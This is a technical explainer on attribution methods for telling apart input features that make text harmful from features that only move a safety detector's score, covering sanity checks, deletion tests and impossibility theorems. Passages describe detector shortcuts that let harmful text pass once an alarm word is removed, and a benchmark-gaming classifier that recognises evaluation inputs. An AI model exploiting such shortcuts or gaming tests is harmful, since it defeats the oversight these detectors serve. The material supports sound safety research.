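# Telling harm-causing input features from detector-fooling ones with attribution methods

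## The two targets and the attribution methods

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input, such as a word, a token, a conversation turn or a pixel, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Developers often use these numbers for debugging, and also to trace a language model's unsafe answers back to particular tokens in the prompt. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on this kind of tracing.

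Many AI products also run a detector, a classifier that judges whether a prompt, a response or a whole conversation is harmful. A guard model is a detector built from a language model. Detectors learn from labelled examples, and they can mistakenly learn a surface pattern that happened to go with the harmful label in the training data. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Toxicity classifiers that rely too heavily on identity words are a well-known example, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021).

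When a detector flags a text, some of the words behind the flag may make the text harmful, while others affect only the detector. Anyone who has to repair the detector, or decide how far to trust it, wants to know which are which. Attribution methods seem suited to this, but it is unclear whether they work. The first difficulty is that there are two quantities to explain, the harmfulness of the text and the output of the detector.

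### Harm and the detector's score

The input is $x$, with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$. Its harm is $H(x)$. When the text itself is the problem, as with an abusive comment, $H(x)$ is a property of the text. When the input is a prompt, $H(x)$ is the harm in the language model's reply, averaged over the possible replies. The detector's score is $D(x)$. The target of an attribution is the output whose causes the method explains, and either $H$ or $D$ can be the target.

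Changing a feature can have four results:

- Both $H$ and $D$ move. The feature causes harm and the detector registers it, as when someone rewrites a harmful request into a safe one and the score falls with the harm.
- Only $H$ moves. The feature causes harm and the detector misses it.
- Only $D$ moves. An alarming word in an innocent sentence pushes up the score. This is a detector-only feature.
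- Neither moves. Most of the filler in a long message belongs here.

An attribution of $D$ alone cannot sort features into these four kinds, because the calculation doesn't use $H$. Suppose two forums run the same detector on the same message, which contains an alarming word. On one forum the word is a harmless figure of speech, while on the other, regular members use it as a threat and it accounts for all of the message's harm. The detector's scores are the same on both forums, so every attribution of those scores is the same too.

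Even a perfect attribution of $D$ separates features into only two groups. The group with large scores mixes features that affect both $D$ and $H$ with features that affect only $D$, and the group with zero scores mixes filler with any harmful detail that the detector misses. The natural remedy is to run the attribution on both $D$ and $H$ and compare the results, though attribution methods differ a good deal.

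### Six ways to score a feature

Let $f$ be whichever target is under study. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called its embedding, so for text, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

The gradient norm measures how fast the output changes when one nudges that embedding:

$$s_i=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\rVert$$

It takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. A norm has no sign, so a word that raises the detector's score and a word that lowers it can look the same. Gradient times input brings the sign back by taking a dot product with the embedding:

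$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this version implicitly compares each feature to a reference value of zero.

Both scores describe the function only at the input, and they fail where the function is flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, gives the one-variable example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so a gradient method assigns the feature little importance there. A detector's output probability also flattens near 1, so gradients may be least informative on the texts it flags most confidently. Taking the gradient of the raw score, before it is converted to a probability, partly avoids this problem, and Bastings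 and colleagues test the two options as separate methods.

Integrated Gradients is a direct answer to the plateau. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and it adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. For text they recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No real sentence has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding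 can stand for an unimportant word. They also argued that their formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offer four new characterizations.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present:

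$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The formula is easier to read as a procedure. Add the features one at a time in a random order, record how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this and showed that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable, completeness among them. These guarantees are weaker than they sound: Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing about how a model responds to a changed feature.

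LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It deletes random subsets of words, runs the model on each mutilated text $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight $\pi_x(z)$ to texts that stay close to the original:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who proposed the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), reported that explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop, and that explaining a large vision network's prediction took about 10 minutes per image. LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee found the weights $\pi_x$ that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

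Leave-one-out deletion is the simplest of the six. Remove the feature, run the model again and take the difference:

$$s_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to sentiment classifiers, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a glowing review that called a film the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer. The word pushed the classifier towards a verdict the review did not support, so it is a harmless analogue of a detector-only feature.

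The practical demands of the methods decide which of them can be used on which target:

| Method | Needs the model's weights | Reference for a missing feature | Cost for one input with $d$ features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Yes | None | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Zero, by implication | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | A baseline the user picks | Usually 20 to 300 gradient passes |
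| Shapley values | No | A baseline or a sample of other inputs | $2^d$ runs if exact, fewer with sampling |
| LIME | No | A rule for removing words | Often thousands of runs |
| Leave-one-out | No | A rule for removing words | $d+1$ runs |

Exact Shapley values are generally infeasible to compute for more than about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey, so people use estimates for all but very short texts. Methods that remove words also give the model sentences with gaps, which are unlike anything in its training data. Lee and colleagues list such unnatural inputs, along with the computation required, as a known source of misleading results.

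### A detector with three features

A small invented case shows what the comparison of $H$ and $D$ can achieve. Let a text have three yes/no features: harmful content, an alarm word and polite wording. The harm depends on the content alone, so $H=\text{content}$. The detector's score is

$$D=0.5\,\text{content}+0.4\,\text{alarm word}-0.3\,\text{polite wording}$$

and the detector flags anything above 0.5. A text with all three features scores 0.6, which earns it a flag.

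Removing the alarm word lowers $D$ to 0.2, well under the threshold, but leaves $H$ at 1. The detector now passes the text, which is as harmful as before. Removing the polite wording instead raises $D$ to 0.9 and also leaves $H$ unchanged. Only removing the content changes both, lowering $D$ to 0.1 and $H$ to 0.

| Feature | Attribution of $H$ | Attribution of $D$ | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1 | 0.5 | Moves both |
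| Alarm word | 0 | 0.4 | Detector-only |
| Polite wording | 0 | −0.3 | Detector-only |

Because this $D$ is a weighted sum, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out all return the same numbers if "absent" means zero, and so does LIME if it may keep all three features. The gradient norm gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, losing the minus sign. The content and the alarm word look like similar contributors in the column for $D$, but the column for $H$ separates them.

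The attributions for $D$ and $H$ have to be kept separate, because attributing the difference $D-H$ can give the largest score to a feature that does cause harm. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the attribution of the difference is the difference of the attributions. In the example, that gives −0.5 for the content, 0.4 for the alarm word and −0.3 for the polite wording. The content is the only one of the three that causes harm, but its score is the largest in magnitude because the detector gives it half the weight that $H$ does.

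Even in this simple case, the scores depend on the baseline, so they can change with the comparison texts even if the detector stays the same. For a weighted sum with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If half of all texts contain the alarm word, the word's score drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If nine texts in ten are polite, the score of polite wording goes from −0.3 to −0.03.

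The attributions also depend on the choice of target. Suppose the target is the detector's verdict, flag or no flag, instead of its score. Across the eight possible texts, the detector raises a flag exactly when the content and the alarm word are both present, with or without polite wording. Polite wording therefore gets zero, although it lowers every score by 0.3. The verdict is the product of two yes/no features, which is also Sarpong and Commey's running example. Against an empty baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the two features 1/2 each. Against a baseline that already contains the content, the alarm word gets 1 and the content gets 0. Both answers are correct for their comparisons, but a reader who sees only the second would conclude that the harmful content had no part in the flag.

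### When either feature is enough

Suppose the detector instead fires ($D=1$) when a text contains the content, the alarm word, or both, and the text in question contains both.

Leave-one-out gives both features 0, because either the content or the alarm word alone keeps $D$ at 1. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with almost this situation to show that single deletions and gradients both give zero once the output has saturated. On the same network, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature 1/2.

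LIME can give each of the two features a coefficient anywhere from 0 to 1/2. If each of the four on/off combinations enters the regression once with equal weight, both coefficients are 1/2. If the weighting strongly discounts the text with both features missing, the regression fits almost only the three texts with an output of 1, and the coefficients shrink towards zero. The user chooses the width of the weighting function.

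With leave-one-out, the content scores 1 on $H$ and 0 on $D$, so it looks like harm that the detector misses. The alarm word scores 0 on both, so it looks like filler. Both labels misdescribe the detector, which reacts to either feature when it stands alone. Shapley values label both features correctly, but they are a poor guide to the effect of any particular edit. Deleting the alarm word from this text leaves $D$ unchanged, even though the word's Shapley value for $D$ is 1/2. Whether the alarm word counts as detector-only depends on whether one means in this text as it stands or across the texts one could make from its parts.

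Attribution methods disagree on trained models too. Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on one sentence with a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. Gradient norm ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

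Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what $v(S)$ means when some features are missing. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, the interventional value fills them in from other texts at random, while the conditional value fills them in with whatever usually accompanies the features that are present. The two agree only when the features are independent, and alarm words and harmful content are strongly dependent. Suppose that one text in ten is harmful and that the alarm word occurs in exactly those texts. On the target $H$, for a harmful text, the interventional version correctly gives the content 0.9 and the alarm word 0. The conditional version gives them 0.45 each, because the alarm word predicts harm as well as the content does. The alarm word, a detector-only feature, would then pass for a cause of harm, and comparing with $D$ would not reveal the mistake. The interventional version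 is therefore the one to use for separating causes of harm from features that merely accompany it, even though it runs the model on odd combinations of features.

### Standing in for harm

The invented example had a formula for $H$, but in practice nobody observes $H$ directly, so an experiment needs a harm proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Common choices are a human reader's label, a score from a judge model (a language model instructed to rate harm), and the probability that the attacked model begins its reply in a compliant way. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that the metrics people can compute and optimize often differ from the ones they care about, and harm proxies are an acute case of this problem.

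Each proxy can err in its own way. Human readers overlook things and disagree about borderline cases. The opening of a response can mislead, since a compliant one may lead to a useless answer and a hesitant one to a dangerous answer. A judge model is also a kind of detector, so it can have its own shortcuts. Suppose the judge in the example computes 0.8 content + 0.2 alarm word. The alarm word then gets 0.2 on the proxy and 0.4 on $D$, so the comparison groups it with the features that move both. This risk is probably greatest when the judge and the detector were trained on similar data, since they may well have learned the same shortcut. The comparison reliably finds where the detector and the proxy differ, but how informative those differences are about harm depends on the proxy.

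The proxy also limits the choice of method. Human labels have no gradient, so the three gradient methods can't be used on them. Leave-one-out on a 200-word message requires 201 labelled texts, and Shapley values require many more. If Integrated Gradients were used on the detector and deletion on the human labels, a gap between the two columns could come from the methods alone, since the OR example shows that two methods can disagree about a single function. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that a disagreement between attributions is informative about the model only if the attributions share a baseline, path and way of removing features. It makes sense to match these when comparing two functions as well.

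### Faithful and plausible attributions

Each of the two attributions can be good in two senses that are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads an explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending and wrongly takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

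Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human opinions of the explanation, since people who understood the model well enough to check it would not need one. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their performance would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

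People expect a detector to react to harm, so an attribution of $D$ looks plausible to them when it highlights the harmful words. In effect, they are comparing it with their own idea of $H$. A faithful attribution of the three-feature detector puts 0.4 on a harmless alarm word, and a reader might well think the method is faulty. Choosing methods by how sensible their highlights look would therefore favour those that hide detector-only features.

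In a classic success for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it looked wrong to readers, who already knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. LIME did not supply that knowledge, which played the same role as an attribution of $H$ in the two-target comparison. The knowledge was easy to come by for email headers, but when a text may or may not be dangerous, the dispute can be about whether a given phrase adds to the danger.

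Human judgement can therefore be a source for $H$, but it cannot determine whether an attribution of $D$ is faithful. Asking a guard model to name the words behind its own verdict does not get around this limit, since *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' self-explanations currently favour what sounds convincing.

Faithfulness and plausibility need not always conflict. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanations from GPT-4 and from standard attribution methods on several language tasks, and its findings suggest that a method could achieve both. This seems likely when a model relies on the words people would choose. But when a detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful attribution should look odd to people.

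Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or even for a particular group of similar inputs. A method that is reliable on film reviews may not be reliable on question answering. By the same reasoning, a method that works well on ordinary messages may not work well on messages written to get past a detector.

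## Sanity checks and deletion tests

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an attribution method is for a particular model, but this is hard because nobody knows in advance which features the model relies on. Researchers can test a method without that knowledge by changing the model and seeing whether the attribution changes, or by deleting the features that the attribution ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Much of this work uses image classifiers, for which an attribution is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the high-scoring pixels.

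### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if an attribution explains a model, a different model should usually get a different attribution. In one test, they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while keeping the rest intact.

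The other test shuffles the training labels and trains the same kind of network on them until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. The network can only memorize the shuffled labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't be explaining what that second network learned about how images relate to labels.

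The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values during the backward pass, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

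In the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the weights are. A map that shows only absolute scores therefore leaves out the signs, which depended most on the weights.

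Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes of brightness. An edge detector uses no model and no training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A one-layer network shows how this can happen. The network slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

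$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area the values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge they differ, and the edge stands out even if the weights are random.

People expect an image classifier to look at the outlines of objects, so a map of edges seems like a plausible explanation. The nearest equivalent for a text detector might be a fixed list of alarming words. Highlights from such a list would look convincing on many flagged messages, but they would be the same for every detector, so randomizing a detector's weights would show that they don't depend on what it learned.

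### The task as a confounder

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the failures may come from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network's map may outline the digit, as the correct map for a trained network does. The two maps then match even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

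In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 experiments correspond to a sum over ordinary tasks only.

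Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's map. In one, each image was a pair of small photographs, and only one determined the label. For example, an espresso might appear beside a baboon, with "espresso" as the right answer. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In their examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the test, highlighting only the photograph that determined the label, while the random network's maps highlighted both photographs.

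Yona and Greenfeld still accept the basic requirement that an attribution must depend on the model to explain it. They object to drawing a general verdict on a method from a few tasks. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise treats a failed check as evidence about a particular combination of network, method and task. This limit matters little to a developer with one detector to examine, who can run the check on that detector.

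Passing is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because both methods passed on the new tasks and the check gave no reason to prefer either. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for its intended use.

A failed weight-randomization test still needs interpretation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. SplitLRP, one method in that paper, produced maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after the last three layers of a network were randomized. A different measure, which compares the structure of the two maps, did show a change. The paper attributes the stability to gradients that grow out of control inside the method, which is a numerical problem rather than a general insensitivity to what the model has learned.

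### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests leave the model alone and change the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, score a set of highlighted words $r$ in two ways. With $m(x)$ as the model's probability for the class it predicted,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the model stays confident when given only those words.

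The invented detector with three features can serve as an example. Its score for a text with harmful content, an alarm word and polite wording is 0.6, and using that score in place of a probability gives:

| Highlighted features | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score of them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Alarm word | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
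| Polite wording | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Content and alarm word | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The highlight that scores best on both measures includes the content and the alarm word, although only the content causes harm. A faithfulness test should give this result, because the detector relies on both the content and the alarm word.

The two measures can also disagree. If the detector fires when either the content or the alarm word is present, highlighting only the content gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. But deleting the content leaves the score at 1 because the alarm word remains, so comprehensiveness is also 0, and only a negative value would be worse.

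Attribution methods give graded scores, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. For a classifier of film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, simple gradients 0.142 and random scores 0.058. LIME's rankings agreed less well than the gradient's with the passages that people had marked as evidence, so anyone choosing between the two by plausibility would have picked the gradient, which did worse on this test. LIME may have had an advantage, because it computes its scores by deleting words, and methods do better on this test when they predict the effect of deleting words.

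### Damaged inputs and retraining

When a model's confidence falls after a deletion, the deletion may have removed evidence, or the gaps may have made the input unlike the model's training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

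Their test, remove-and-retrain, builds on this finding. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced up to 90% of them starting with the highest ranked, and trained five new networks for each percentage replaced. If a method ranks the pixels well, removing its top pixels should reduce the new networks' accuracy more than removing random ones.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random rankings on three large image datasets, and no better than an edge filter. The plain gradient had passed both of the 2018 sanity checks, so a method can depend on the model's weights and still do badly at a task people might want it for. The scores' signs may be part of the problem, since removing them by squaring the scores lifted all three methods slightly above chance.

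VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better, far outperforming random rankings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on a set of small images. When Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a fast approximation of Shapley values ranked the pixels, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone, but Grad-CAM and several other methods found pixels that mattered.

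Remove-and-retrain has a weakness that is a particular problem for detectors. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is a different model from the one under study, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is gone. Suppose that an alarm word appears in every harmful training text and no others, and that the detector relies only on that word. An attribution correctly ranks the word first. After the word is removed, the retrained detector can learn from the harmful content and may be as accurate as the original. If it is, the attribution scores poorly on the test even though it found the shortcut.

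Without retraining, damaged inputs can make features falsely appear to affect only the detector. Suppose that any gap in a text lowers the invented detector's score by 0.2 because gaps are unfamiliar. Leave-one-out then gives the alarm word 0.6 instead of 0.4, polite wording −0.1 instead of −0.3, and every filler word 0.2. A human reader sees no change in harm when a filler word is removed, so each filler word would seem to affect only the detector.

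### Three attempts at repair

One solution is to replace words instead of deleting them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the parts of a text highlighted by an attribution method so that the text still reads naturally but fits a different label. They then measured the share of the text that the editor had to be allowed to rewrite before the classifier changed its answer. This share should be smaller for more faithful attributions.

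An input counted as unnatural if the classifier's underlying language model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of a sample of original sentences. For sentences from film reviews, the results depended heavily on the model. With Gemma-2b-instruct, a general-purpose model, replacing the highlighted tokens with a placeholder made at least 93% of the inputs unnatural, and deleting them made between 20% and 81% unnatural. The editors made less than 11% unnatural. With a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, no kind of replacement made more than 2.3% unnatural. Developers often fine-tune guard models for a single task, so plain deletion may produce fewer unnatural inputs for them than for a general-purpose model, but this evidence comes from one small model.

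On the fine-tuned model, ranking tokens by gradient norm required rewriting about 34% of them on average, compared with 45% for random rankings and 46% for Integrated Gradients. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran Integrated Gradients with only five steps, far fewer than it usually needs, so the comparison is a little unfair to that method. On the general-purpose model, no method consistently beat random rankings when the task was sorting news stories by topic.

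Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may change a classifier's answer by exploiting the classifier's shortcuts. This is a serious limitation for safety detectors, because the test counts a changed verdict as a success whether the rewritten text has become harmless or is just as harmful as before and differs only in a feature that affects the detector but not the harm.

A different approach corrects the model's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier of brain scans that correctly finds a tumour in an intact image. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier changed its answer to "healthy", with the tumour still in plain view. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked inputs $x'$ and on intact inputs $x$:

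$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\Bigr)$$

The bias measure is zero if masking leaves the overall class frequencies unchanged. A linear correction, $Wz+b$, to the classifier's raw scores $z$ reduces the bias without changing the classifier. The correction is fitted so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the original answer on the intact one. On chest X-rays, it reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while retraining the whole model reduced it only to 0.027.

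The correction takes little compute, but its goal is questionable for a detector. It is fitted to preserve the original answer even when masking has removed the decisive evidence, whereas a detector should change its verdict when the harmful content is gone. The attributions also describe the corrected classifier, but the developer has to repair the one in use.

A third option for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is attention masking, which stops the model from attending to the removed parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*) compared it with painting over parts of breast MRI scans. They removed the highlighted regions step by step and recorded the area under the model's confidence curve. A lower value means a better attribution.

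When regions were painted black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random rankings 0.355, so the test barely separated them. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random rankings 0.512. The order of the best two methods also depended on how the regions were removed, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The much smaller gap between Grad-CAM and random rankings under black paint is the more reliable finding, though it comes from a single model with 57% accuracy.

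Attention masking does not always solve the problem. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a form of it on Gemma-2b-instruct, between 63% and 81% of the inputs counted as unnatural. Sridhar and colleagues found that, on tabular breast cancer data, a model with built-in support for missing values had about twice the missingness bias of the same kind of model with average values filled in. A developer would have to check how a detector reacts to each kind of removal before trusting a deletion test on it.

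### Scores that disagree and scores that can be gamed

Plain gradients ranked pixels worse than chance in remove-and-retrain, but gradient norms performed best on film reviews. Different models and data surely explain some of this discrepancy, but deletion tests can disagree even on a single network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested one classifier of small images by deleting pixels in two orders. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input and SHAP did best. When they deleted the least relevant first, the ranking reversed. A good attribution should leave the output almost unchanged in this test, but gradient times input came last, and the edge detector, which ignores the model, was among the best. One reason is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing them with an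 average colour removes little information.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in this study was 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues present this as an example of what can go wrong and do not claim that it holds for every model. The variation still matters to someone examining one flagged message, because the method with the best average may not be the best for that message.

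Deletion scores can also rise without any improvement in the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave a classifier an extra component that detects whether the input is an ordinary text, a set of highlighted words, or the text left after those words are deleted. The classifier treats ordinary texts as before, but for the other two kinds of input it returns whatever confidence gives the best score.

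On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of one attribution method from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts did not change and its explanations typically didn't either. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without the trick. Hsia and colleagues also obtained top scores on EVAL-X, a benchmark designed to prevent a related kind of cheating.

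Nobody is likely to build such a component by accident. But the experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on a model's outputs on inputs that may never occur in use, and a company could exploit this to make its detector look explainable.

### An alarm word that passes the tests

Even without gaming or damaged inputs, passing these tests would not show that a method can separate harm-causing features from detector-only ones. Suppose a method gives the alarm word in the three-feature example its correct score of 0.4. Randomizing the detector's weights changes that score, and so does training it on shuffled labels. Deleting the word lowers the detector's output by exactly 0.4, and so does a natural replacement without the alarm. The method rightly passes every test because it describes the detector accurately, even though the word adds nothing to the harm.

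None of these tests uses $H$, so every result would be the same on a forum where the word is a real threat. Poolpol and colleagues similarly note that a faithful explanation in medicine can have no clinical use if the model relies on a confounder.

The tests still help a developer choose a method to apply to $D$. Attributions computed on a harm proxy need their own check. If the proxy is a judge model, the developer can randomize its weights in the same way, but there is no equivalent test for human readers.

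Deletion works with either kind of proxy, but damaged text is a problem here too. A reader may rate a message as harmless because the gaps make it unreadable, and then even filler words can appear to cause harm. Deleting whole turns from a conversation avoids broken sentences but gives a coarser answer. Replacing single words keeps the message readable, but whoever chooses the replacements must decide which wording is harmless.

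## Theorems on what attribution cannot reveal

A deletion test can show that an attribution method worked on one detector, but not what its scores guarantee in general. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP score of zero for an alarm word does not guarantee that changing the word would leave the detector's output unchanged. They also proved that, for a large class of models, no cleverer way of interpreting the scores would help.

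Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this inference. In a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

### Guessing a model's behaviour from its scores

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, with the output at the baseline averaged if the baseline $\mu$ contains several inputs:

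$$\sum_j\phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

The method must also be linear in a narrow sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the same score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties, so the theorem limits what a user can learn from their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but have not proved one. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties at once, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

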